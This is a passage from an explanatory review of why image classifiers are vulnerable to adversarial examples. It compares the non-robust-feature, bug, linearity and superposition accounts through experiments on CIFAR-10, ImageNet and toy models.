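To find out whether photographs contain features like v, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they then took a second photograph at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the first, and gave it the first photograph's label. The patterns that the adversarially trained network responds to therefore match the label, while whatever remains of the second photograph is unrelated to the label on average.

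They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter, which gave a non-robust set. Its images still look mostly like the random starting photographs, so most of the labels look wrong to a person.

Finally, they trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on normal and perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 0.25 or 0.5, which would change each color value by 1.2 or 2.3 brightness steps if spread evenly.

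| Training | Normal images | Perturbed, 0.25 | Perturbed, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on the robustified set raised accuracy on the smaller perturbations from 4.5% to 48.2% without any adversarial training of the new network. This shows that the same architecture and training method can produce more or less fragile networks depending on the data. Networks with other architectures gave similar results, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights. The robustness came from an adversarially trained network, though, and much of it was lost in the transfer to the new one.

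The 87.7% result is more surprising, because the network learned to classify normal photographs from images that look mislabelled. But this procedure set no tight limit on how much the pixels could change, so the images may contain some visible traces of the labelled class.

### Perturbed images with the wrong label

The third construction limits the size of the changes. Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose a target class, and perturbed the photograph until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the limit, here a Euclidean length of 0.5. They then labelled the perturbed photograph with the target class. The target was random in one version and always the next class in the list in the other, where cats were labelled "deer" and deer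 were labelled "dog".

Visible features cannot help a network trained on the next-class version classify normal photographs. If it learned shapes, it would label cats as deer and score close to zero on correctly labelled test images. The table gives the results for new networks trained on these sets and for a control in which an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations. "Shifted labels" means that "deer" counts as the right answer for a cat.

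| Target class | Source of perturbations | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary network | 63.3% | – |
| Random | Adversarially trained network | 25.2% | – |
| Next in list | Ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Next in list | Adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the 43.7% means that the perturbations contained patterns that help classify untouched photographs, and that the new network relied on them more than on the visible shapes. In the control, where the perturbations contained few such patterns, the network learned the shapes and got nearly everything wrong. On a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad animal groups, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

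In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target version on five medical image datasets, changing no pixel value by more than four brightness steps. A network trained only on the relabelled tissue slides reached 59% accuracy on unperturbed ones, compared with 11% for guessing. In all five datasets, networks trained this way had practically zero accuracy on perturbed test images, as expected if they had learned only non-robust features.

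### Non-robust features in unaltered images

If non-robust features are useful, discouraging them should lower accuracy on familiar images. Mouton and colleagues found this drop in all five collections. On the tissue slides, accuracy fell from 89% with ordinary training to 76% with adversarial training. On slides artificially corrupted by changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast, adversarial training did better, reaching 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for ordinary training. The patterns that help on familiar images seem to reduce accuracy when image quality changes, even without an attacker.

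Non-robust features may also cause some errors on ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the photographs, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. Removing the finest detail from the photographs in the second group corrected 32% of the ordinary network's errors on them, which suggests that the fine detail had caused those errors.

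Some of this recovery may simply be due to how the photographs were selected. The 4.3% includes only photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so any change that alters close decisions will correct a few of them. Cropping 2% from the edges had a similar effect, removing 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the group and adding 873 others. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail from these photographs onto others, the network repeated the wrong answer in only 0.17% of pairs. Whether such detail misleads the network evidently depends on the rest of the image.

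The ordinary network's average confidence in these errors was 52%, which is high for a thousand classes but far below the near-certainty that perturbed images can produce. One would expect this difference if only some non-robust features in a natural photograph happen to favour the wrong class, while an attacker can shift many of them towards it.

### Did the source network leak something else?

The relabelling experiment uses a trained network to produce the perturbations, so the new network might be learning something other than non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that random target labels start out unrelated to the visible features, so a perturbation that pushes those features even slightly towards the target class creates a weak correlation that the new network can learn.

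To measure this, he trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features known to be robust. On normal test images, it reached 23.5% with random targets, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but only 6.8% with next-class targets. Robust features may therefore account for part of the 63.3%, and the same doubt applies to the medical results, which also used random targets. The 43.7% from next-class targets is much less open to this doubt. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the next-class set partly to exclude such leakage.

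Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, proposed that the new network was indirectly copying the old one. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, relabelled the training photographs with its predictions, and kept the 18,768 it had got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another variant, he used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, which produced labels such as "8" for a dress. A new network trained on these labelled pictures classified 91% of real digits correctly.

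Engstrom and colleagues reply that they intended the new network to copy the old one's features. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a "frog", a new network trained on that label learns to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is somewhat useful on real images. The copying would not work if the old network's features were useless on those images.

Wallace's result shows that a model can learn from wrong labels without perturbations. But his model could have learned visible features from the photographs, such as the green background. In the next-class set, the visible features support the wrong answers, so the perturbations seem to be the only thing from which a model could have learned the right ones.

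### Perturbations that carry no feature

A perturbation can also change a network's answer without containing anything useful. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed such perturbations with the help of ten more networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start. Instead of only lowering the attacked network's loss for the target class, he lowered

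loss(attacked network, target class) + average loss(other ten networks, true class).

The first term makes the attacked network give the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks' answers correct. This should remove any pattern that all the networks have learned to associate with the target class.

| Perturbation (at most 8 brightness steps) | Fools attacked network | Same wrong answer from a new network | Trained on relabelled images: true labels | Trained on relabelled images: shifted labels |
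|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations were almost as effective as standard ones against the attacked network but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on the perturbed images, each labeled as the next class, learned the visible shapes but nothing that helped it on normal photographs. So a network can have weaknesses that reflect no pattern in the data, which Nakkiran calls bugs.

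He also built a dataset in which bugs are the only possible explanation for adversarial examples. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Once a ResNet18 had memorised the wrong labels, it failed on almost all test images after changes of 0.01. It was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels.

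Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant to show only that useful non-robust features exist, and that fixing bugs would therefore not be enough, not that features explain all adversarial examples. They also stress that networks trained on the next-class set rely more on the invisible features than on the visible ones. That was true in their own experiment, by 43.7% to 16.2%, but Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations gave the opposite result, 23.7% to 40.4%. Which features the networks rely on more evidently depends on the method used to make the perturbations.

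Nakkiran also objects to the definition. From any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that has the same value on every real image but a very different value on a slightly changed version of it. Every dataset therefore has useful non-robust features by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. They concede that their definition allows such artificial cases, but argue that their experiments exclude them. If the perturbations had altered only the useless part of such a feature, training on them would not have taught a network to classify normal photographs. The experiments therefore support the account better than the formulas do.

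### Other learning methods cannot use them well

A pattern that helps a classifier can be of little use for other tasks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing parts of an image, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. The researchers then added a linear classifier to each network and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained by the same method on the original photographs.

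Networks trained with contrastive learning kept 79% of the usual accuracy on the robustified images and 43% on the non-robust images. The worst of the four methods, one of which was ordinary training with labels, kept 79% and 31%. Ilyas and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two sets when training with labels alone. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one learning method, rather than real features of the images.

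Their appendix suggests that each training method learns its own shortcuts. When they made non-robust images with a contrastive network, another contrastive network trained on those images reached 60% accuracy, but ordinary labelled training reached only 19% and the other two methods 10% to 14%. This is evidence against the idea that non-robust features belong to the photographs regardless of the training method. It is much weaker evidence against the explanation of classifier errors, which requires only that these patterns be useful to classifiers trained on labels. Engstrom and colleagues had already said in 2019 that some features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

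### Why perturbations transfer

In the linearity account, deceptive inputs transfer between networks because all networks trained on a task resemble the same linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues propose an explanation that does not depend on linearity, in which networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features affects all of the networks.

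They tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on normal photographs to estimate how readily it learns the ResNet-50's features. Then they measured how often perturbations made for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned more from the next-class images were also easier to fool. Five architectures is a small sample, but Nakkiran's perturbations also fit the pattern, since they did not transfer and a network trained on them learned nothing useful.

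Li, Wang and colleagues found that how well perturbations transfer between networks depends more on the learning method than on the architecture. Perturbations transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. This fits the feature account if different methods lead to different non-robust features. The piecewise linearity of the units explains it less easily, because networks trained by different methods can share that property.

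The separation between methods is incomplete. Perturbations made with the ordinary classification loss lowered a classifier's accuracy from 79% to 0.8%, while those made with the full contrastive objective lowered it only to 70%. A simplified version of the contrastive objective, which only pushes the activations away from their original values, lowered it to 33%.

### Sorting features from bugs

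Nakkiran showed that bugs exist, but not how often ordinary attacks exploit them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet50 networks. For each attacked network, they trained four more copies from different random starts and averaged the copies' softmax outputs. They compared this average before and after the perturbation using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Their measure is

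distance between the outputs for the original and perturbed image ÷ average distance between the outputs for real images of the two classes.

A value near 1 means that the perturbation affected the other copies as much as replacing the image with a real one of the wrong class. A value near 0 means that it hardly affected them, so the weakness is specific to the attacked network. Values below 0.10 count as bugs in the table, which covers only successful attacks. Limits are in brightness steps per pixel value.

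| Training | Limit | Accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 3 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 8 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

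In ordinary networks, the weakest attacks mostly exploit bugs. At a perturbation size of eight steps, a common limit in such tests, almost every successful attack alters features that the other copies share. Both sides of the 2019 dispute therefore described a real weakness, and the size of the perturbation largely determines which one an attack exploits.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment as one of two checks on the measure. New networks trained on images with ordinary perturbations correctly classified 62.0% of normal photographs when the perturbations had random targets and 33.4% when they had next-class targets. When the researchers used Nakkiran's method to make perturbations that do not transfer, these figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

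The other check applied the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. A network trained this way should rely on patterns that survive such changes. The perturbations could move each value by up to 16 steps. After the random changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label, compared with only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones. The network classified 85.7% of the non-transferring examples correctly again. Bugs of this kind would probably be of little use on a physical object, because the camera's position varies from one image to the next.

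The measure counts anything the copies have in common as a feature. The copies share an architecture and a training procedure, so a flaw that this design always produces would also count. Crawford and colleagues also say that the two types probably lie on a continuum.

The third training method in the table, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly. It considerably reduced the share of bugs, but the shortest perturbation that altered shared features had an average length of 0.38, the same as with ordinary training. After adversarial training, the average was 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore seems to remove bugs while leaving non-robust features in place, which supports the distinction between the two.

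### What a robustified dataset fails to pass on

Later tests of robustified datasets gave weaker results than the original 48%. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022), Tsilivis, Su and Kempe used AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, to test networks trained on such a dataset. With changes limited to four brightness steps, accuracy was 0.02% for a small convolutional network and 0.98% for the older AlexNet.

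The apparent robustness in weaker tests was traced to overconfidence. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the softmax output minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When a network assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, all these slopes are close to zero, and an attack that follows them stalls. This makes the network look robust, but attacks that use a different objective still succeed.

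Li, Wang and colleagues point out that this study did not use random crops and flips in training. When they added them, they measured 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, and 19% for perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, close to the 22% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust.

Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap and looked for its cause. On photographs perturbed by eight brightness steps, an adversarially trained network classified 61.6% correctly, and a network trained in the ordinary way on a robustified set classified 2.0% correctly. At three steps, the figures were 83.2% and 42.2%. An ordinary network classified 3.7% correctly at three steps, so the robustified set helped against smaller perturbations.

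Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at eight steps were bugs, which does not support the explanation that robustified images protect a network against changes to its features but not against bugs. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. In a further test, this network served as the filter for another dataset. Judged by eye, the new images looked more like those of the non-robust set than those of the robustified set.

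Crawford and colleagues explain this by suggesting that robust features are built from many useful non-robust ones. An adversarially trained network combines these so that small changes to some of them do not alter the result, but a new network trained on the same images can learn the non-robust features without learning how to combine them. On this view, a dataset only makes features available, and how a network processes the image determines which features it uses and how fragile they are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also proposes a cause inside the network, the overlap between stored features.

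## Experiments that change or take apart the network

A network can learn fragile features even from images selected to contain robust ones, so part of the explanation must lie inside the network. If the linearity account is right, the logits should change at a fairly steady rate as an attack moves an image away from its starting point. If the superposition account is right, attacks should exploit features that overlap because a layer has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

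### Counting the bends along an attack

A ReLU network bends wherever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every bend on the straight line between two images. Between the bends caused by earlier layers, the input to a unit changes at a constant rate. If it goes from q to r and these have opposite signs, it crosses zero at a fraction q/(q − r) of the way. The method finds these crossings for the first layer, cuts the line there, and repeats the calculation for the next layer on each piece. This often takes only seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units.

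In the three-class toy network, a sign step of size e lowers the left unit's input from 0.5 to 0.5 − 4e and leaves the other two units unchanged. A full step of e = 0.2 lowers that input to −0.3. The input crosses zero at e = 0.125, and from there the unit's ReLU output stays at zero. The tank logit minus the truck logit falls from 1 to −1 by that point and then stays at −1, whereas extending the original slope to e = 0.2 would predict −2.2. The answer changes from tank to truck at e = 0.0625, well before the ReLU output reaches zero, so the attack succeeds even though the network is not linear over the whole step.

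Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from real images to versions that the fast gradient sign method had altered enough to change the network's answer, and compared them with lines of the same length in random directions. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the attack lines crossed many linear regions, usually more than the random lines did, so the original and altered images did not lie in the same region. In one of the two sets of results, the median attack line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the attack lines crossed no more regions than the random ones.

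Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linearity account. They also acknowledged that "one linear region" is a stronger condition than the account needs. If a line crosses many regions whose slopes are nearly the same, the attack will still work as the derivation predicts. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece of the line, weighting the pieces by length. The average error was over 250%, which suggests that the slopes change a great deal along the line.

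This second test is also inconclusive, because the attack depends only on the slope in one direction. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel is 1 or −1. Further along the line, every slope has halved and gained a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.5. The difference between the two gradients is then about 255% as long as the original gradient. But the attacker moves each pixel according to the sign of its original slope, so the random amounts mostly cancel. They typically change the total slope along the step by about 250, while the halved slopes still contribute 5,000. The loss therefore keeps rising about half as fast as at the start, despite the large difference between the gradients.

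The measurements rule out the strict version, in which a network acts as one linear function between an image and its adversarial example. A looser version, in which the slope along the step keeps its sign and much of its size, could still be true, and would fit the correlation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between gradient size and vulnerability.

### The shape of the boundary around an image

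In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied the surface where the answer changes. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. They also tested random mixtures of these directions.

The boundary stayed close in all of these directions. In an ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 lowered accuracy from 95% to 2% in the first direction and to 10% in the tenth. The perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. These results are consistent with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples fill broad regions, and are strong evidence against the original idea that they sit in tiny, isolated pockets.

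The boundary was curved, though, more so near adversarial examples than between pairs of real test images, and more so within the attack directions than within random ones. Paiton and colleagues measured this in networks with ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because their method needs a function without sharp bends. The result still agrees with the bend counts in ReLU networks, where attack directions were also less linear than random ones.

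Both studies found that adversarial training makes a network more linear near its images. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, and Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries. If networks were fragile simply because they were too linear, one would expect the opposite. The result is still compatible with the formula behind the account, because the damage from a small step depends on how large the slopes are. A network with small, constant slopes is both very linear and hard to fool. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer bends help make a network robust or merely accompany robustness.

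Replacing the ReLU units is another way to make a network less piecewise linear. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared ReLU with three smooth alternatives in adversarially trained networks. The smooth units were no better than ReLU in most cases with a standard training recipe, but one of them, SiLU, did better with a longer and more elaborate recipe on CIFAR-10. The sharp corner in ReLU therefore seems to matter less than the training, at least in adversarially trained networks.

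### Tilting a linear classifier

A linear classifier has no bends, so it allows a cleaner test of whether linearity is enough to cause the problem. In their black-and-white problem, Tanay and Griffin had already found a linear classifier that small perturbations cannot fool. To work out what separates such a classifier from a fragile one, they compared each linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The strength of the adversarial examples depends on the angle between the two classifiers' decision boundaries.

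For example, suppose the average images of two classes lie at 1 and −1 along one direction of the input space, and all real images lie within 0.001 of zero along a second, perpendicular direction. The nearest-centroid classifier uses the first coordinate as its score, while a tilted classifier adds ten times the second coordinate. On real images, the two scores differ by at most 0.01, so their accuracy and confidence are practically the same.

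The average image of the upper class is a distance of 1 from the original boundary, but only 1/√101, or 0.10, from the tilted one. The angle between the classifiers is 84 degrees, and the new distance is the old one multiplied by the cosine of that angle. Moving the image by 0.2 in the worst direction changes its score from 1 to −1, so the classifier becomes as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. Tilting the boundary further can make this distance arbitrarily small.

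*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) follows up on this idea by applying the construction to a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s in MNIST. Increasing the tilt made the classifier steadily easier to fool but left its performance on ordinary digits unchanged. All the classifiers in this series are equally linear and have the same number of inputs, so linearity cannot explain why some are easier to fool than others. But the tilt was deliberate, and the experiment gives no reason to think ordinary training produces large tilts.

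In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) found a similar dependence on the data in a deep network. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of three image sets, all with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the first set, each class had random pixel values from its own brightness band, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47. The second set contained ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the third, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so two images from one class often differed more than two versions of one photograph in different classes.

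Under fast gradient attacks, the brightness classifier was the most robust and the style classifier was the least. Robustness fell when the researchers made the brightness bands overlap. A ReLU network can evidently be robust without special training if the classes are far enough apart.

### Logit size and the sum-to-one rule

Li, Fan and colleagues also tried to separate the two parts of the 2014 explanation, linearity and the softmax's forced choice among classes. They used the fast gradient sign method to attack small MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units.

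To test the effect of linearity, Li, Fan and colleagues varied weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The accuracy curves for different penalties crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so the penalty had no clear effect on how often the networks were wrong. The confidence curves were clearly separate, and the researchers took this as evidence that linearity contributes to high confidence. However, a ReLU network with smaller weights is still piecewise linear, so the experiment varied the size of the logits rather than linearity. As in the earlier linear example, the size of the logits affects confidence more than it affects the answer.

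To test the effect of the sum-to-one rule, one experiment replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class. A sigmoid turns a logit z into 1/(1 + exp(−z)) independently of the other classes, so all ten outputs can be low at once. For logits of −98, −99 and −100, three sigmoids would all give practically zero, while the softmax outputs would still sum to one.

Confidence under attack was lower with sigmoid outputs than with a softmax, as the researchers had predicted, but the effect on accuracy depended on the size of the attack. Accuracy fell faster with the softmax for changes below about 0.1 per pixel, but further with the sigmoids for larger changes. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that in the softmax network, any loss of probability for the right class immediately raises the probability of a wrong one, which speeds up the first errors. With sigmoids, a strong attack can raise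 the probability of a wrong class without lowering the others.

In a third experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues both replaced the last linear layer with RBF-like units, whose response fades with distance, and dropped the requirement that the outputs sum to one. These networks were clearly more accurate than ordinary ones under strong attacks, and their confidence fell as the attacks grew stronger. They concluded that linearity and the sum-to-one rule do more harm together than separately.

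The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the combination, because a full test would also include the new last layer with a softmax. Another weakness is that the attack may stall, as in the weaker tests of robustified datasets, because units that fade with distance can have slopes close to zero. The finding about confidence is more secure than the one about accuracy, and it agrees with the drop in errors on noise that Goodfellow and colleagues saw when they removed the softmax.

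### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition account concerns the features inside a layer rather than pixels. In this account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can store three features if their directions overlap.

The most even arrangement puts three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. The dot product of any two, which measures their overlap, is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds the sum of the three vectors, each multiplied by its strength. A later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product of that sum with the first vector, which gives

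reading 1 = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

Raising feature 2 by 1 therefore lowers the readings of features 1 and 3 by 0.5 each.

| Strengths (1, 2, 3) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one feature is present, a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which recovers the right values. When two are present, the readings are wrong, and in the second row the ReLU removes feature 2. If features rarely occur together, a network loses little by storing them this way.

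Interference can change which class wins only when the spacing is uneven, because with even spacing the strongest feature always has the highest reading. Let the tank vector be (1, 0), the truck vector (0, 1), and the vector for a third feature, such as foliage, (−0.6, 0.8). An image with strengths of 0.6 for tank, 0.4 for truck and 0 for foliage has the right readings. Raising foliage to 0.2 lowers the tank reading to 0.48 and raises the truck reading to 0.56. The network now outputs "truck", although tank is still the strongest feature in the image.

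An attacker can use a smaller perturbation by changing all three features. The truck reading minus the tank reading changes by −1 for each unit of tank, by 1 for each unit of truck and by 1.4 for each unit of foliage. The shortest perturbation that makes the readings equal changes the features in those proportions and has a length of 0.10, compared with 0.14 if there were no overlap.

The gain is small here because only one other feature interferes. If 100 features each overlap with the truck vector by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the truck reading by 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linearity derivation, with features in place of pixels. The superposition account adds that the network is sensitive because it saves space by storing unrelated features in overlapping directions.

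### Controlling superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using a toy model by Elhage and colleagues. The model compresses 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstructs them through a ReLU. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature is present. The model represents more features by letting them overlap when features are rare, but gains nothing from overlap when every feature is always present.

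Researchers trained 30 models, with features present from 100% of the time in some to 10% in others. They perturbed the inputs by a tenth of their average length and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Vulnerability rose with the estimated number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The arrangement of features therefore matters as well as how much they overlap.

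They also ran the experiment in reverse, using adversarial training to make the models more robust. This lowered the number of features per dimension when the inputs were equally sparse. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Many of the robust models were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which again suggests that how the features are arranged also affects robustness.

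The first experiment is weakened because changing how often features appear also changes the data. A model that has learned more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to use. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make attacks harder, since fewer units are active. The adversarial training experiment also helps answer this objection, because it changes superposition while the data stay the same.

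The estimate of features per dimension comes from the sum of the squared weights, so doubling all the weights would quadruple it. This would be a serious problem in an ordinary classifier, but it isn't in the toy model, which uses the same weights to compress and reconstruct the input and so cannot rescale them freely.

### Predicting attacks from overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy task closer to classification. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers could recompute the right answer after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's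 answer but not the right answer.

They proved that the best attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's vector and the difference between the two class vectors, as in the foliage example. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the predicted perturbations with those that projected gradient descent found. The average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

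These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the predicted direction in a linear network is the gradient of one logit minus the other, so an attack that follows gradients should find it whether or not features overlap. The interventions are better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily lowered accuracy under attack. When the researchers forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes did not change that class's inputs.

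Li, Fan and colleagues saw a similar effect on real digits. They trained nine MNIST classifiers on between two and ten digit classes, and robustness fell as the number of classes rose, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. Superposition could explain this, but so could the larger number of boundaries around each image.

The toy task also gave a new result on transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and tested attacks from one network on another:

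- When the inputs were independent of one another, the networks arranged the class vectors in very different ways, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When inputs from pairs of classes tended to occur together, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred.
- When neighbouring classes in a circular order tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% transferred.

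A rotation makes no difference because it preserves every overlap. The pattern arises because features that often occur together must not interfere with each other, which leaves fewer workable arrangements.

The 5% result fits poorly with the 2014 explanation, which attributes transfer to a shared linear classifier. These networks were entirely linear and solved the same task with over 95% accuracy, yet they had different weaknesses. The result also suggests that some of Nakkiran's bugs might be overlaps that one network happens to have and its copies do not.

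### From toy models to image classifiers

Nobody has a complete list of the features in an image classifier, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues used the last layer, where each class has a known weight vector. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the pixel changes pushed each class's logit. They correlated these pushes with the overlaps between class vectors, leaving out the original and target classes.

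| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In one case, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit, in line with the overlaps. But a strong correlation is hard to avoid when ten logits depend on only two numbers, because any movement towards one class must also change the other logits. The CIFAR-10 network with two dimensions was also only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the one with ten. With one dimension per class, the overlaps in the last layer explain little of the attack on CIFAR-10, although earlier layers might still contain superposition.

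A network without a narrow layer can also behave as if it had one. Stevinson and colleagues trained 384-dimensional transformers on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of weight decay. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create weaknesses. But the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how easily they succeed, so it does not establish that weight decay made these networks more fragile.

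Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition throughout a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. More superposition should make the rebuilding less accurate. For a given number of active features, the error was smaller for adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary network, and it decreased as robustness increased.

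Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Adversarial training might instead make activations simpler in some other way, for instance by making them vary along fewer directions.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active at the last stage of the network. The average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 for images altered by the weaker fast gradient method, and 351 for images altered by projected gradient descent. One would expect the last figure, 2.8 times the average for ordinary images, if projected gradient descent works through many overlapping features. But the autoencoders may also activate many features simply because a strong attack produces activations unlike those in their training data.

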